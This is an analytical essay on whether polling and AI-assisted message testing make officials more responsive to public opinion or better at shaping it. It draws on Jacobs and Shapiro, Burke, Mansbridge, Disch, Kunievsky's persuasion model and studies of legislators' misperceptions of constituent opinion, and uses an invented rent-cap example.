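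All three profit if campaigns believe them, though that doesn't make them wrong. A campaign that reads 20,000 replies about rents will surely learn something, but what the three promise campaigns differs somewhat from what democratic theorists expect of officials. Missey wants campaigns to measure engagement, conversation quality, "responsiveness" and relationship-building, and notes that requests for donations or volunteers work better after some rapport. Responsiveness here means answering people's texts, which a campaign could do perfectly without ever reconsidering a policy. Tatterson tells consultants that AI will give them more control over their messaging.

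### The defense of pandering

The case for giving officials better information about public opinion assumes that they should follow it. Jacobs and Shapiro are pessimistic about how politicians use polls, but they don't consider following public opinion a vice, which is why they object to the word "pandering". According to a review of their book in the Claremont Review of Books, they think officials should generally do what the public wants on large and visible questions such as health care or taxes, and may use their own judgment only on routine matters outside the public eye and in rare national emergencies.

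Verba argues that if people are the best judges of their own needs, an official who overrules them must know something they don't. A governor may know more than tenants about how rent caps affect construction, but is unlikely to know better than they do how much a 9% rent increase would hurt them.

This defense allows officials to go against the majority at times. In Verba's survey on abortion, twice as many people held the strongest pro-choice position as held the strongest pro-life one. But abortion accounted for 58% of the pro-life group's political activity and only 11% of the pro-choice group's. Verba thought it fair for officials to give extra weight to strongly held views, but he also valued polls because they at least show officials that the activists are not the whole public.

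The Claremont reviewer replies that representatives have a duty to judge what is best for their constituents, and that the American Founders rejected pandering for that reason. This argument is persuasive when voters misunderstand a policy's effects, but much less so when voters and the official want different things.

The same review contains some of the best evidence for the optimists. After Democrats lost heavily in the 1994 elections, President Bill Clinton moved toward the middle of public opinion on welfare reform and balancing the budget. The reviewer calls this a major qualification to Jacobs and Shapiro's claim that polls don't determine policy. But Clinton also had pollsters before 1994, so information was probably not enough by itself, and it seems to have taken a defeat to make him act on it.

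### What the argument depends on

This applies to AI-tested messages only if the tests cover policies as well as wording. As the rent-cap example showed, comparing descriptions of one bill can't reveal that voters prefer another. The people who write the questions also decide which answers voters can give. Rymon recounts that in 2019 the French government and the Yellow Vest protesters each ran an online consultation using the same software. The government's version offered four themes and a restrictive questionnaire, and did not show which proposals were popular. The protesters' version offered eight themes, let people submit and vote on proposals, and ranked the results. A campaign's testing records would be the most direct evidence of whether it tested policies. If every message in them fits the position the candidate already held, the candidate could not have learned of a more popular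 one from the tests.

Officials must also use the results to choose their positions. Suppose an official's policy is a weighted average,

*A* = (1 − *w*)*G* + *wP*

where *G* is the official's guess at what voters want, *P* is the policy the official personally prefers, and *w* is the weight on that preference. Voters want a 3% cap, the governor prefers 10%, and *w* is 0.5. If the governor thinks voters want 5%, the result is a 7.5% cap, and an accurate poll brings it down to 6.5%. With a *w* of 0.9, the poll moves the cap only from 9.5% to 9.3%.

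Accurate information can even move policy away from voters. A governor who wrongly thought voters wanted a 1% cap would settle on 5.5%, then raise it to 6.5% after seeing the poll. So the hopeful view depends on officials putting real weight on public opinion, and it holds most reliably when they mistakenly think voters are closer to their own preferences than voters really are. The view would be weakened if officials who received accurate opinion data changed only their speeches, or if they voted no differently from similar officials who didn't receive it. Field experiments on legislators can test whether the votes differ.

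Finally, the voters a campaign measures have to resemble the people the official represents. Verba noted that refusal rates in leading academic surveys had already risen from under 10% to between 25% and 30%. AI texting has a far lower response rate, and Missey describes the people who reply as a campaign's "most engaged audience". Campaigns also have reason to study people whose votes might change, but an official represents firm opponents and nonvoters too.

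Texting more people doesn't correct for differences in who replies. Suppose 60% of adults in a district rent and 40% own their homes, and that 80% of renters and 35% of owners support a rent cap, so overall support is 62%. If 4% of renters and 9% of owners answer a campaign's texts, support among those who reply will be about 53%, whether the campaign texts ten thousand people or a million. A campaign that knows who rents can correct for this by giving renters' answers more weight, but it can't so easily correct for differences between the renters who reply and those who don't.

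## The case that testing helps officials simulate responsiveness

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Jacobs and Shapiro argue that American politicians gave less weight to what voters wanted from the 1970s onward, even as they worked more closely with pollsters. They think politicians had come to use polls mainly to win support for policies they had already chosen.

### Why an official might prefer to change opinion

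Jacobs and Shapiro assume that politicians want both to enact certain policies and to win reelection. The policies may reflect a politician's own convictions or the wishes of party activists, donors and allied interest groups. When these supporters want something that most voters don't, a politician who sides with the voters may lose volunteers and contributions and face a challenger in the next primary, while one who sides with the supporters may lose the general election.

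Jacobs and Shapiro argue that disappointing supporters has become riskier for politicians since the 1970s. The parties in Congress moved apart, individual lawmakers became more independent, and interest groups multiplied. By the 1990s, most members of Congress thought their careers depended more on party activists than on voters in the center. Jacobs and Shapiro make an exception for the months before a presidential election, when ordinary voters pay the most attention.

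Research on wording can make it easier for politicians to go against the majority, because polls and focus groups show which words, symbols and arguments make people more comfortable with a policy. The Republican pollster Frank Luntz and Clinton's pollster Dick Morris both described their work in roughly these terms, saying that politicians use a poll "to reshape your argumentation for the program" and win people over without changing the program. Jacobs and Shapiro call this manipulation when it leads people to opinions they wouldn't hold if they were well informed.

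Most of this effort goes into priming rather than arguing that a policy is good. Republicans in 1995 talked about "big government" so that people would judge their proposals by a general unease about government. Jacobs and Shapiro think such talk can change how people see a new, specific proposal, though it often doesn't. It rarely changes people's values or their support for established programs such as Social Security. By the same logic, the governor might convince voters that a rent-cap bill is badly drafted, but probably couldn't stop tenants from wanting lower rents.

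### Clinton's health plan and the Contract with America

The book's main case is President Clinton's attempt in 1993 and 1994 to provide health insurance for everyone. Jacobs and Shapiro conclude that ideology, personal preferences and the expected demands of allies determined the plan. The White House and party leaders in Congress then used polls to decide how to present their proposals.

Part of the evidence comes from interviews. Minnesota Daily's *Study shows Clinton ignored public will* reports that the two researchers spoke to more than 100 people who had advised or worked in the executive and legislative branches. Interviews can reveal what a poll was for, which the questionnaire often can't. But officials like to say that polls don't decide their policies. According to Washington Monthly's *The Other War Room* (2002), George W. Bush's White House often used polls but took great care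 to hide it, because people dislike polling and admire leaders who claim to ignore it. An aide who says that the president chose a policy on principle may be telling the truth, but would probably say the same thing if it were false.

Support for Clinton's plan fell by about 20 points between September 1993 and the following summer. Jacobs and Shapiro attribute this to a polarized debate, which the press magnified, that made people worry about their own coverage. But the plan is an awkward example of defying the public, because they also say that the public wanted universal insurance and a requirement that employers help pay for it, and Clinton's plan included both. The White House may well have used polls mainly to sell the plan, but most people supported it at the outset.

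The second case fits the argument better. After winning the House in 1994 on the "Contract with America" platform, Republicans under Speaker Newt Gingrich proposed large reductions in spending on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to help pay for a tax cut. They also sought major changes in education and environmental policy. Jacobs and Shapiro say these proposals departed from public opinion and that Republicans relied on crafted talk to win support for them. Republicans lost House seats in 1996 and 1998.

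Neither side got much of what it wanted, but Jacobs and Shapiro found that crafted talk worked better for opponents, who only had to make people uncertain about a major change. This may favor the governor, who wants to stop a new policy rather than pass one. Jacobs and Shapiro also argue that politicians' faith in crafted talk does harm even when the talk fails, because that faith encourages them to pursue policies they would otherwise have dropped.

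Jacobs and Shapiro also counted how often policy followed opinion. The public wanted a policy change in 38 cases during Clinton's first two years, and the government moved with opinion in 14 of them (37%), compared with 67% in Ronald Reagan's second term. They acknowledged that Clinton's supporters might blame Congress for blocking what the president wanted. This weakens the count as evidence for crafted talk, because it doesn't distinguish a popular bill that died in committee from one that officials talked the public out of. The count does show that extensive polling can coexist with little responsiveness.

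### What presidents asked in private

Records that a White House kept for its own use are better evidence of its intentions than interviews. In *Segmented Representation*, Druckman and Jacobs (2007) used Reagan's private polls to see whose opinions the White House measured and whose opinions Reagan followed in his public statements.

The White House paid close attention to particular groups. Its poll results on domestic issues included separate figures for independents, high earners, Baptists or Catholics 71% of the time. When polls on taxes, government spending and Social Security gave results by income, 84% included figures for the highest earners. On defense spending, 99% of results included figures for Republicans.

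Druckman and Jacobs then scored Reagan's policy statements from 1 (most liberal) to 5 (most conservative). They used every news conference and national address, plus a random half of his other speeches and documents. For each statement, they found the latest relevant poll at least a month old and tested whether its results predicted what Reagan said, controlling for his earlier statements on the issue.

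| Issues | Whose views Reagan's statements followed |
|---|---|
| Domestic policy in general | The public, and independents more strongly |
| Taxes, spending and Social Security | The public, and high earners much more strongly |
| Family values and crime | Baptists and born-again Protestants, but not Catholics |
| Defense spending | Republicans, and the share of all voters calling themselves conservative |

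On defense, Reagan's statements moved in the opposite direction from the views of independents and Democrats.

These results only partly support the pessimists. Reagan's statements on domestic policy somewhat followed the general public. When opinion on an issue was 10% more conservative than average, his statements were about 4% more conservative. High earners' opinions and Reagan's statements may also have moved together because both reacted to the same events. And the study covers what Reagan said, not what became law. Still, it is hard to explain why a White House that wanted to represent everyone equally would follow Baptists on crime and Republicans on defense.

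Druckman and Jacobs's *Who Governs?* covers the private polls of Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon and Reagan. They argue that presidents mostly made policy for affluent and well-connected people, ignored the public on issues that never became salient, and primed voters to think about the president's personality. They say Reagan's administration used polls to learn how to appeal to people through charm and keep their attention on policies they already liked, while it pursued tax cuts that mainly benefited the affluent. The idea goes back to Jacobs and Shapiro's *Issues, Candidate Image, and Priming*, an article on John F. Kennedy's polls in the 1960 campaign, which treats a candidate's issues and image as parts of one strategy.

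The archives also contain failures. In an interview excerpted in MinnPost's *Book reveals how presidents use polling manipulate us* (2015), Druckman and Jacobs say that Johnson's confidence that he could move opinion contributed to blunders over Vietnam, and that Reagan abandoned a proposal to make Social Security voluntary after polls revealed a public backlash. They take this as evidence that presidents can't shape opinion as they please. Reagan's case is also an example of what optimists hope private polling will do, which is to show presidents that a policy is unpopular and lead them to drop it.

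Outside researchers cannot yet do the same research on recent presidents. Druckman and Jacobs said they expected that Barack Obama's White House also used polls to find the best words and arguments, but they had no access to its records. Shapiro and Jacobs apply the idea to Obama's health reform in *Simulating Representation*, though they note that the public had long favored the reform's main aims, such as wider access to insurance and regulation of insurers.

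Outside groups also divide their audiences. National Review gives the example of FWD.us, a coalition of technology leaders that supported an immigration bill in 2013. It sponsored one organization that stressed the bill's toughness to conservatives and another that appealed to liberals. The writer calls this crafted talk "at its best". Sending people different messages isn't deceptive in itself, because a bill can be both tough and generous. It becomes a problem if each side would oppose the bill after reading the other side's message. Synthetic respondents could make this approach much cheaper.

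### Two objections from presidential history

Some evidence suggests that politicians do use polls to choose policies. If Geer is right that polls make the public's wishes easier to learn, politicians should make fewer unpopular choices by mistake. Clinton's preparations for reelection seem to fit this account. Time's *Masters of the Message* describes how the pollster Mark Penn tested more than 100 policies for a speech that would effectively open the campaign. Penn also tested 20 paragraphs, each with a different vision of the presidency.

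Jacobs and Shapiro can accept this, since they expect responsiveness to rise before presidential elections, and by their count it rose slightly in the fall of 1996. They also accept that opinion influenced minor proposals, such as school uniforms, and a few major ones, such as that year's increase in the minimum wage. Another reason for caution is that the ideas on Penn's list came from White House aides and Cabinet officials. The poll could find the most popular policy that the administration was already willing to consider, which is more responsive than testing only words, but it couldn't reveal a popular policy that nobody in the administration liked.

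The other objection is that presidents are bad at changing minds. The White House Transition Project's *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (2020) concludes that a president's success depends on recognizing existing opportunities and "rarely if ever depends on the power to persuade." Its examples of failure include Clinton's health plan and George W. Bush's attempt to change Social Security. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books likewise observes that both parties had the new techniques but neither became much better at getting its way.

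Jacobs and Shapiro's own cases largely support this objection. But an official can sometimes survive an unpopular decision without changing anyone's mind about it, by directing attention elsewhere or describing the decision so vaguely that voters can't tell what happened. The failures in those cases also come from closely watched fights, whereas Druckman and Jacobs think presidents had more freedom on issues that voters hardly noticed.

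### Kunievsky's model of cheaper persuasion

If changing public opinion has usually been too difficult, making it easier could matter a great deal. Kunievsky (2025) analyzes this possibility with a mathematical model in *Polarization by Design*. In each period, an "elite" (whoever holds power) chooses between two policies but can enact one only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can spend resources to change public support.

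Let *p* be the share that supports the policy the elite wants, *H* the value of that policy to the elite, and *c*(*x*) the cost of moving opinion by *x*. The cost rises faster than the distance, so moving ten points costs more than twice as much as moving five. If *p* is below one half and there are no later periods to consider, the elite pays to change opinion only when

*c*(½ − *p*) < *H*

Otherwise it accepts the policy the majority wants. It never pays for more than 50% support, because additional support would cost more without any benefit.

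The result changes when the elite has to plan ahead without knowing which policy it will want later. Opinion stays where the elite leaves it, and an evenly divided public is cheap to persuade either way. The elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split, sometimes when the public already agrees with the elite. Kunievsky calls an even split "maximal polarization", although people can divide evenly without feeling strongly. When persuasion gets cheaper, the elite intervenes more often and moves opinion faster.

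Kunievsky's analysis becomes more complicated when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split in opinion then helps the successor, who can reverse the policy at no cost. The current elite may therefore push opinion so far toward its own side that the successor won't find it worth the cost to push it back. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions. Cheaper persuasion makes a majority easier to build but also easier for the successor to undo, so it has to be larger to be safe. In Kunievsky's numerical examples, high persuasion costs can preserve large, stable majorities, while low costs bring opinion back toward an even split.

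Jacobs and Shapiro describe officials who enact policies that most people oppose and then try to limit the damage. In Kunievsky's model, by contrast, no policy passes without the support of at least half the public. A researcher comparing laws with polls would therefore find perfect congruence, even if the elite had manufactured every majority.

Kunievsky doesn't specify the elite's motives. It may want to enrich itself, or it may know that a policy would help people who don't yet support it. Some of the other assumptions are harder to accept. In the model, only the elite in power can influence opinion in a given period, whereas opponents' replies did much to defeat Clinton's plan. Opinion also doesn't change between periods. The model leaves out salience and has only two policies, so nobody can present a weak bill as a strong one. Kunievsky cites experiments on AI persuasion but doesn't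 use them to estimate *c*, and doesn't test whether any real government behaves this way.

### What cheaper persuasion does to the rent-cap decision

The same reasoning applies to the governor, using invented costs. Suppose that the legislature will drop the strong rent cap if support falls from 62% to 50%, and that the governor won't veto a bill that most voters still want. The governor and allies would pay up to $5 million to stop the bill. Moving opinion by *x* points costs $50,000 × *x*² before AI and half that afterward.

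| Initial support for the cap | Cost before AI | Cost after AI | What the governor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $1.25 million | $0.63 million | Campaigns against it either way |
| 62% | $7.2 million | $3.6 million | Gives in before AI, campaigns against it after |
| 70% | $20 million | $10 million | Gives in either way |

Before AI, it was worth it for the governor to fight the bill if no more than 60% of voters supported it. With AI, the limit is about 64%. Halving the cost increases the number of points worth trying to win from 10 to about 14. It doesn't double to 20 because each additional point is harder to win than the last.

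The earlier estimates for campaign ads give a rough idea of whether AI would halve the cost. An average ad moved opinion by 1.2 points. Testing ten messages on people raised that to 1.74, and screening a hundred AI-written messages before the testing raised it to 1.97. With this cost formula, a message that works *m* times as well divides the cost of a given change by *m*². A governor who already tested ten messages would save about 22% by adding AI, while one who had never tested any would save about 63%. At 62% support, the governor's decision changes once costs fall by about 31%.

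These figures suggest that AI matters most to officials who couldn't previously afford testing. A president with a staff of pollsters gains relatively little, while a governor or state legislator might gain a lot. The calculation is rough because it relies on ads about candidates and on guesses about how accurate simulated tests are. Optimists hope AI will inform small offices about public opinion, but it would also help those offices the most in avoiding following it.

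A successor who wants the cap makes the governor's victory less secure. If support is at exactly 50%, the successor can enact the cap without spending anything. Suppose support starts at 45% and the successor would also pay up to $5 million. Before AI, the governor could protect the policy by pushing support down to 40%, at a cost of $1.25 million. After AI, the successor can raise support further with the same money, so the governor has to push it below 36%, which costs about $2.1 million even at the lower prices. If persuasion became 96% cheaper than it was before AI, no majority would be large enough to protect the policy.

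In Jacobs and Shapiro's version of the problem, the governor has to persuade far fewer voters. Suppose the governor is willing to veto the bill and only wants to limit the electoral damage. If 62% of voters support the cap and one supporter in twenty would switch votes over a veto, the governor would lose 31 votes per thousand, but will accept losing at most 20. An ordinary explanation wins back a fifth of those voters, which reduces the loss to 25, so the governor signs. A well-tested explanation wins back two fifths, which reduces the loss to 19, so the governor vetoes. Support for the cap is still 62%, and the governor had to keep only about 12 voters per thousand, rather than change the minds of 120.

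Tenant groups can test messages too. If their ads persuade one supporter in fifteen to switch because of a veto, instead of one in twenty, the loss before any explanation rises to 41 per thousand. The governor's best explanation would reduce that loss only to about 25, so the governor would sign the bill after all.

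## The case that politicians may legitimately shape opinion

Suppose support for the rent cap was 40% two years ago, and tenant groups and a few legislators raised it to 62% by campaigning. A governor who now campaigns against the cap is doing what its supporters did. Some theorists of representation conclude that officials can do more than follow public opinion or pretend to follow it, because politicians help form it. An older argument defends only the right to act against public opinion, not the right to change it.

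### Burke's trustee

Edmund Burke, in *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, told the voters who had just elected him to the British Parliament in 1774 that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He argued that a representative who gave up that judgment to please voters would be betraying them. Political theorists call a representative who follows his own judgment a trustee, and one who follows voters' wishes a delegate.

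The contrast combines several questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* credits the theorist Andrew Rehfeld with separating them: whether lawmakers aim at the good of everyone or only some people, whose judgment they rely on, and how far they respond to the threat of losing office. A governor who vetoes the cap to protect the housing supply could be a trustee in the first two respects and still worry about reelection. One who vetoes it to please landlords who donated to the campaign also defies the majority, but Burke's argument doesn't justify that veto, because he wanted members to serve the interest of the whole nation.

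Burke also said that representatives should give constituents' wishes great weight and communicate with them without reserve. A veto with an honest explanation fits that advice much better than presenting the weak bill as the strong one. Burke acted against Bristol's wishes, notably on trade with Ireland, and caused so much discontent that he withdrew from the 1780 election there, which he could not win. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat. Bristol's voters could get rid of a trustee they disliked because they knew what he had done.

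Jacobs and Shapiro accept that leaders must sometimes defy ill-informed opinion and let the public judge them afterward. They cite Richard Nixon's opening to China and Franklin Roosevelt's arming of merchant ships before the United States entered the Second World War. But they object to politicians who ignore the public on a growing list of policies and "supply no explicit justification for it."

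### Acting on what voters will think later

In *Rethinking Representation*, Mansbridge (2003) distinguishes several forms of representation. In the traditional "promissory" form, voters judge officials by their campaign promises. In the "anticipatory" form, officials do what they think voters will reward at the next election. Opinion can change before then, so neither an old promise nor today's poll settles what the official should do. If the governor expects support for the cap to fall from 62% to 45% once people have seen its effects, a veto could count as representing the voters of two years from now.

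Madison expected members of the House to look ahead in much the same way. But the governor can also spend those two years trying to cause the predicted fall in support. Mansbridge therefore holds that this kind of representation should be judged by "systemic" criteria, rather than by criteria for the relationship between one representative and the voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge's later work describes a "deliberative accountability" in which officials and constituents question each other and explain their reasons. A governor who only broadcasts the case against rent caps would not meet that standard, even if the case was good.

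The prospect of being judged by voters disciplines officials most when voters can see by election day whether a policy worked. Stanford's business school describes a game-theoretic model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Ken Shotts in which an incumbent seeking reelection must choose between a popular policy and an unpopular one that the incumbent believes is better for the public. Shotts calls choosing the unpopular policy "true leadership".

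The earlier veto figures illustrate how persuasion affects such a choice. Suppose a veto loses 31 votes per thousand if voters still think it was wrong at the next election, but gains 10 if events have proved the governor right by then. A governor willing to accept an expected loss of 20 will veto the bill if the chance of being proved right in time is above about 27%. Because housing takes years to build, the real chance may well be lower. The well-tested explanation cuts the 31-vote loss to 19, so the governor will veto the bill even with no chance of being proved right in time.

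Message tests also measure opinion too early to guide an official who acts on how voters will judge a policy after living with its results.

### Disch on preferences that politicians help to create

The political theorist Lisa Disch questions whether voters have settled preferences for officials to follow. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she describes a "dilemma of democratic competence": researchers expect officials to respond to what people want, but also find that what people want depends on the context in which they form their views. Disch thinks the problem lies with this expectation rather than with voters. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, she cites research finding that groups form and define their interests in response to what representatives say and propose.

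On this view, representatives mobilize people by telling them what a conflict is about and giving them a reason to join it. Disch, who was also an Ann Arbor City Council member at the time, gives an example in a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022). In the 1970s, few Americans worried about lead in their gasoline until others raised the issue and persuaded the public to pay more for unleaded fuel.

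Disch's argument is partly about equality. Organizing is hard, and wealthy people who feel their property is under threat are the most likely to manage it unprompted. If officials waited for demands to arise on their own, landlords might be well organized long before tenants were. Verba's comparison of welfare and Social Security recipients supports this point. But Verba concluded that officials should ask quiet people what they think, while Disch wants politicians to give them something to rally around.

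If politicians help create the preferences they later claim to represent, it is hard to see why officials should get credit for following them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics call this account of representation a "normative dead end" for that reason. Disch replies that theorists can still judge the conditions under which people form their preferences by asking who gets to make claims, whom those claims target, and what chance the audience has to respond. She proposes judging the legitimacy of representation by "reflexivity", roughly how far citizens can examine where their own preferences came from.

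The reply works better if politicians create only some preferences, and Jacobs and Shapiro found that values are harder to shift than views of specific proposals. A tenant's wish for lower rent doesn't come from a politician. But whether the tenant thinks a 3% cap is the way to get it may depend a good deal on what politicians say, and the governor has a fair claim to take part in that argument.

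### A definition of manipulation

Anyone who defends shaping opinion needs a way to tell leadership from manipulation, or the defense will also justify every successful piece of spin. Jacobs and Shapiro take their definition of manipulation from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book on mass opinion. It means moving people to opinions they would not hold "if aware of the best available information and analysis".

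Consider three messages the governor might use:

- **A true argument.** "The state housing agency forecasts that the strict cap would cut apartment construction by a third." Assume that this is the best forecast anyone has.
- **A true but selective one.** "Apartment permits fell 40% in the year after a nearby city capped rents." They did, but they also fell 35% in similar cities without a cap, because interest rates rose.
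- **A misleading label.** The governor calls the weak bill, with its 10% limit and its exemptions, "a cap on rent increases".

A survey experiment could apply the definition by adding a group that receives full information: the forecast, the comparison cities, the likely savings for tenants, and the terms of each bill. The figures below are invented.

| Message | Opinion measured | No message | Message only | Full information |
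|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction forecast | Opposes the strong bill | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Fall in permits | Opposes the strong bill | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| "A cap on rent increases" | Supports the weak bill | 45% | 62% | 38% |

The forecast brings opinion closer to what it would be with full information. The permit figure raises opposition by five points, three more than full information would, so more than half of the increase depends on what the figure leaves out. The label distorts opinion the most, raising support for the weak bill by 17 points when full information would have lowered it by seven.

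Read strictly, the definition counts too many messages as manipulation. Some tenants who turn against the cap after hearing the forecast would support it again if they knew how much rent it would save them, so even this true argument would count as manipulating them. No message can contain everything relevant. It seems more reasonable to ask whether a message leaves people closer to their informed opinion than they were before, which the forecast does on average.

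Zaller's definition also wrongly permits some lies. A voter might come to oppose the cap because the governor falsely said that it would close half the state's apartment buildings. If the voter would have opposed it anyway with full information, the governor did not manipulate the voter under this definition, so a rule against lying needs a separate justification.

### Who decides what the best information is

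Someone has to determine what belongs in the table's full-information column, and economists may disagree about how much a rent cap reduces construction. A state agency could decide whose forecast is best, but the governor may have appointed its director. Landlords and tenant groups would fight over the membership of any independent panel. Anyone who dislikes the majority's opinion can also claim that people would think differently if they knew more. For example, the governor could dismiss the 62% as the product of misleading tenant campaigns. Officials could then use a definition meant to protect the public from them as an excuse to ignore public opinion.

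The difficulty gets worse if the definition becomes law. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jacobs and Shapiro propose a new corollary to the Bill of Rights that would let citizens debate "without facing poll-honed campaigns to manipulate their evaluations." The reviewer doubts that anyone could enforce such a right without "draconian restrictions" on what elected officials say, and asks how the right would spare speech that informs people. These objections are a strong argument against making the definition enforceable, though voters and journalists could still use it to criticize a governor.

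One reply is that many cases don't need an expert judge. Anyone can check the label against the text of the weak bill, for example. Predictions about construction are much harder to settle, so the definition is more useful for claims about what a policy contains than for claims about what it will do.

Another option is to replace the judge with opponents. The governor's staff and the tenant groups could each write part of what the fully informed group reads, and each would include whatever the other side preferred to leave out. Tenant groups would certainly mention the cities without caps. This approach is similar in spirit to Disch's questions about who can make claims and who can answer them. It doesn't guarantee the truth, since both sides may be wrong or may want to omit the same facts, and the result could still depend on which side writes better.

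Disch offers a different test in the Democracy Paradox interview, using the journalist Mark Danner's account of how the United States and Britain went to war in Iraq. In Danner's account, the two governments had already agreed to fight when they staged a search for weapons of mass destruction and an ultimatum to Saddam Hussein. Disch considers this worse than lying, because leaders pretended to be finding out whether the war was justified after they had decided on it.

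Her test depends on what the speaker is doing, so applying it doesn't require knowing what informed voters would think. A governor who promises landlords a veto and then tours the state claiming to listen to tenants would fail it, even if every statement on the tour were accurate. But the test wouldn't catch a governor who sincerely believes that the permit figure proves the case. It also requires evidence of when the official made the decision, which outsiders rarely have, though dated records of a campaign's testing could supply some.

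### What a test of persuasion leaves out

An ordinary message test compares only the "no message" and "message only" columns of the table. The label produces the largest difference, at 17 points, followed by the permit figure at five and the forecast at one. A campaign that relied on this test would choose the label, the message that takes voters furthest from their informed opinion.

With different invented numbers, the forecast could have won. The procedure favors neither good arguments nor bad ones, because the score contains no information about truth. An extension of the earlier formula for picking the best message makes this more precise. Let *ρ* be the correlation, across a campaign's drafts, between how accurate a draft is and how well it persuades. As before, *r* stands for the accuracy of the test, and *E*(*k*) grows slowly with the number of drafts, *k*. If errors in the test are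 unrelated to accuracy, the winning draft will differ from the average draft in accuracy by about

*ρ* × *r* × *E*(*k*)

standard deviations. If *ρ* is zero, the winner will on average be exactly as accurate as a draft picked at random, no matter how many drafts the campaign tests. If *ρ* is −0.2 and *r* is 0.7, the winner of ten will be about 0.22 standard deviations less accurate than average, and the winner of a thousand about 0.45. If *ρ* is +0.2, the winner will be more accurate by the same amounts. AI lets campaigns raise *k*, so it magnifies whichever relationship exists between truth and persuasion. Experiments can estimate that relationship, and it may differ from one issue to another.

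A campaign could also check drafts for accuracy before testing them, and it should lose less by doing so as AI makes drafts cheaper. If half of a hundred drafts fail the check, the campaign can still pick from 50, and *E*(*k*) falls only from 2.51 to 2.25. When *ρ* is zero, the check reduces the gain from testing by about a tenth. The reduction is larger if the inaccurate drafts were the more persuasive ones.

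Checking each sentence for errors would catch an invented statistic, but the permit figure and the label would both pass. To catch them, the campaign would have to show some respondents the message with the other side's reply and the terms of the bill, then rank messages by how much support remains. Campaigns have a selfish reason to run this test when they expect a well-funded opponent to make that reply. On an issue few voters follow, tenant groups may not have the money to answer, in which case the governor loses nothing by using the label.

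## What officials do when they learn what voters think

Optimists about opinion research expect that officials often misjudge their constituents and will vote differently once they learn what those constituents think. Jacobs and Shapiro would expect many officials to keep their policies and change how they describe them. Surveys of politicians, experiments on legislators and a set of once-secret German polls offer evidence on both predictions.

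### How far off officials are

The fullest evidence on officials' mistakes about public opinion comes from *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017), the manuscript of an article published the following year. Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 survey responses from American politicians in 2012 and 2014. In the main survey, state legislators and candidates for state legislatures estimated what percentage of people in their districts would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." About a fifth of the candidates they contacted replied. A separate survey, conducted the same year as the main one, asked 56,200 Americans nearly identical questions.

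Even a survey that large includes few people in any one legislative district, so the two researchers also used multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates how opinion varies with traits such as education and race, then weights those estimates by how common each trait is in the district. In the earlier example, renters favored a rent cap more than owners did, and support was 62% in a district where 60% of people rented. The method would predict about 49% support where 30% rent. This method and a simple average across districts gave similar results. The table shows the simple averages for 2014.

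| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for certain working immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Police may question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
| Employers may refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |

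Politicians overestimated support for the conservative side on every issue. Their error on assault rifles was about as large as that of the governor imagined earlier, who thought 45% of voters backed a rent cap that 62% wanted.

Their estimates did track differences in opinion between districts, but were too conservative overall. Both parties made this mistake, Republicans more than Democrats. In districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought their constituents opposed it by three to one.

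Experienced politicians may have given a low estimate of support for background checks because they expected popular proposals to lose support during a campaign, as rent control seems to in California. But then they should also have given a low estimate for letting police question suspected illegal immigrants, another change from existing policy, and they overestimated support for that.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error comes partly from who contacts politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion, a gap that had not existed in earlier decades. If this is the cause, the bias could shrink or reverse when different people become active. But the bias also appears outside the United States. Pilet and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany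 and Switzerland and found that a majority had a conservative bias.

People who work in politics without holding elected office misjudge public opinion in a different way. In an interview with Grossmann (2024), *Elites misperceive the public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas describes a survey of lobbyists, journalists, civil servants and others. Respondents overestimated public support for policies they strongly favored by about 12 points, and underestimated it by about as much for policies they strongly opposed. Furnas found no general conservative bias in their estimates, and suggests that elected officials' estimates have one because officials hear directly from people who call, write and attend meetings.

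Why officials misjudge voters matters for the optimists' argument. An official misled by unrepresentative mail from constituents may welcome a poll, while one who assumes that sensible people share his or her views may suspect the poll is wrong.

### Votes in New Mexico

Officials who misjudge what voters think may not act on a correction. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether they do during a special session of New Mexico's legislature in the summer of 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

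This experiment is the best single piece of evidence for the optimists, because it measured real votes and the legislators who received the data were chosen at random. The survey was also large for such a small state, with about 95 respondents for each of New Mexico's 112 legislators. With that many respondents, a sensible legislator using the earlier formula for combining state and district data would move their estimate about 60% of the way from the statewide figure to the district's own. With ten respondents, they would move it 13% of the way.

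The experiment may have understated the effect, because legislators talk to each other. Suppose the results change the votes of 30% of the legislators who receive them, and 10% of the others hear about the results from a colleague and change their votes too. Comparing the two groups would then show an effect of only 20 percentage points.

Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the votes, assuming that legislators share information mostly with colleagues of similar ideology, and estimated a total effect about twice as large as the original estimate. But other researchers trying to replicate this found a coding error that had made all legislators equally close to one another, and Coppock (2017) withdrew the conclusion in a correction to the paper.

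In the corrected analysis, the best estimate is that receiving the results lowered a legislator's probability of voting for the bill by 25 percentage points (95% interval −62.5 to +17.5) and that indirect exposure lowered it by 15 (95% interval −32.5 to +20). Coppock concluded that the experiment was too small to detect sharing.

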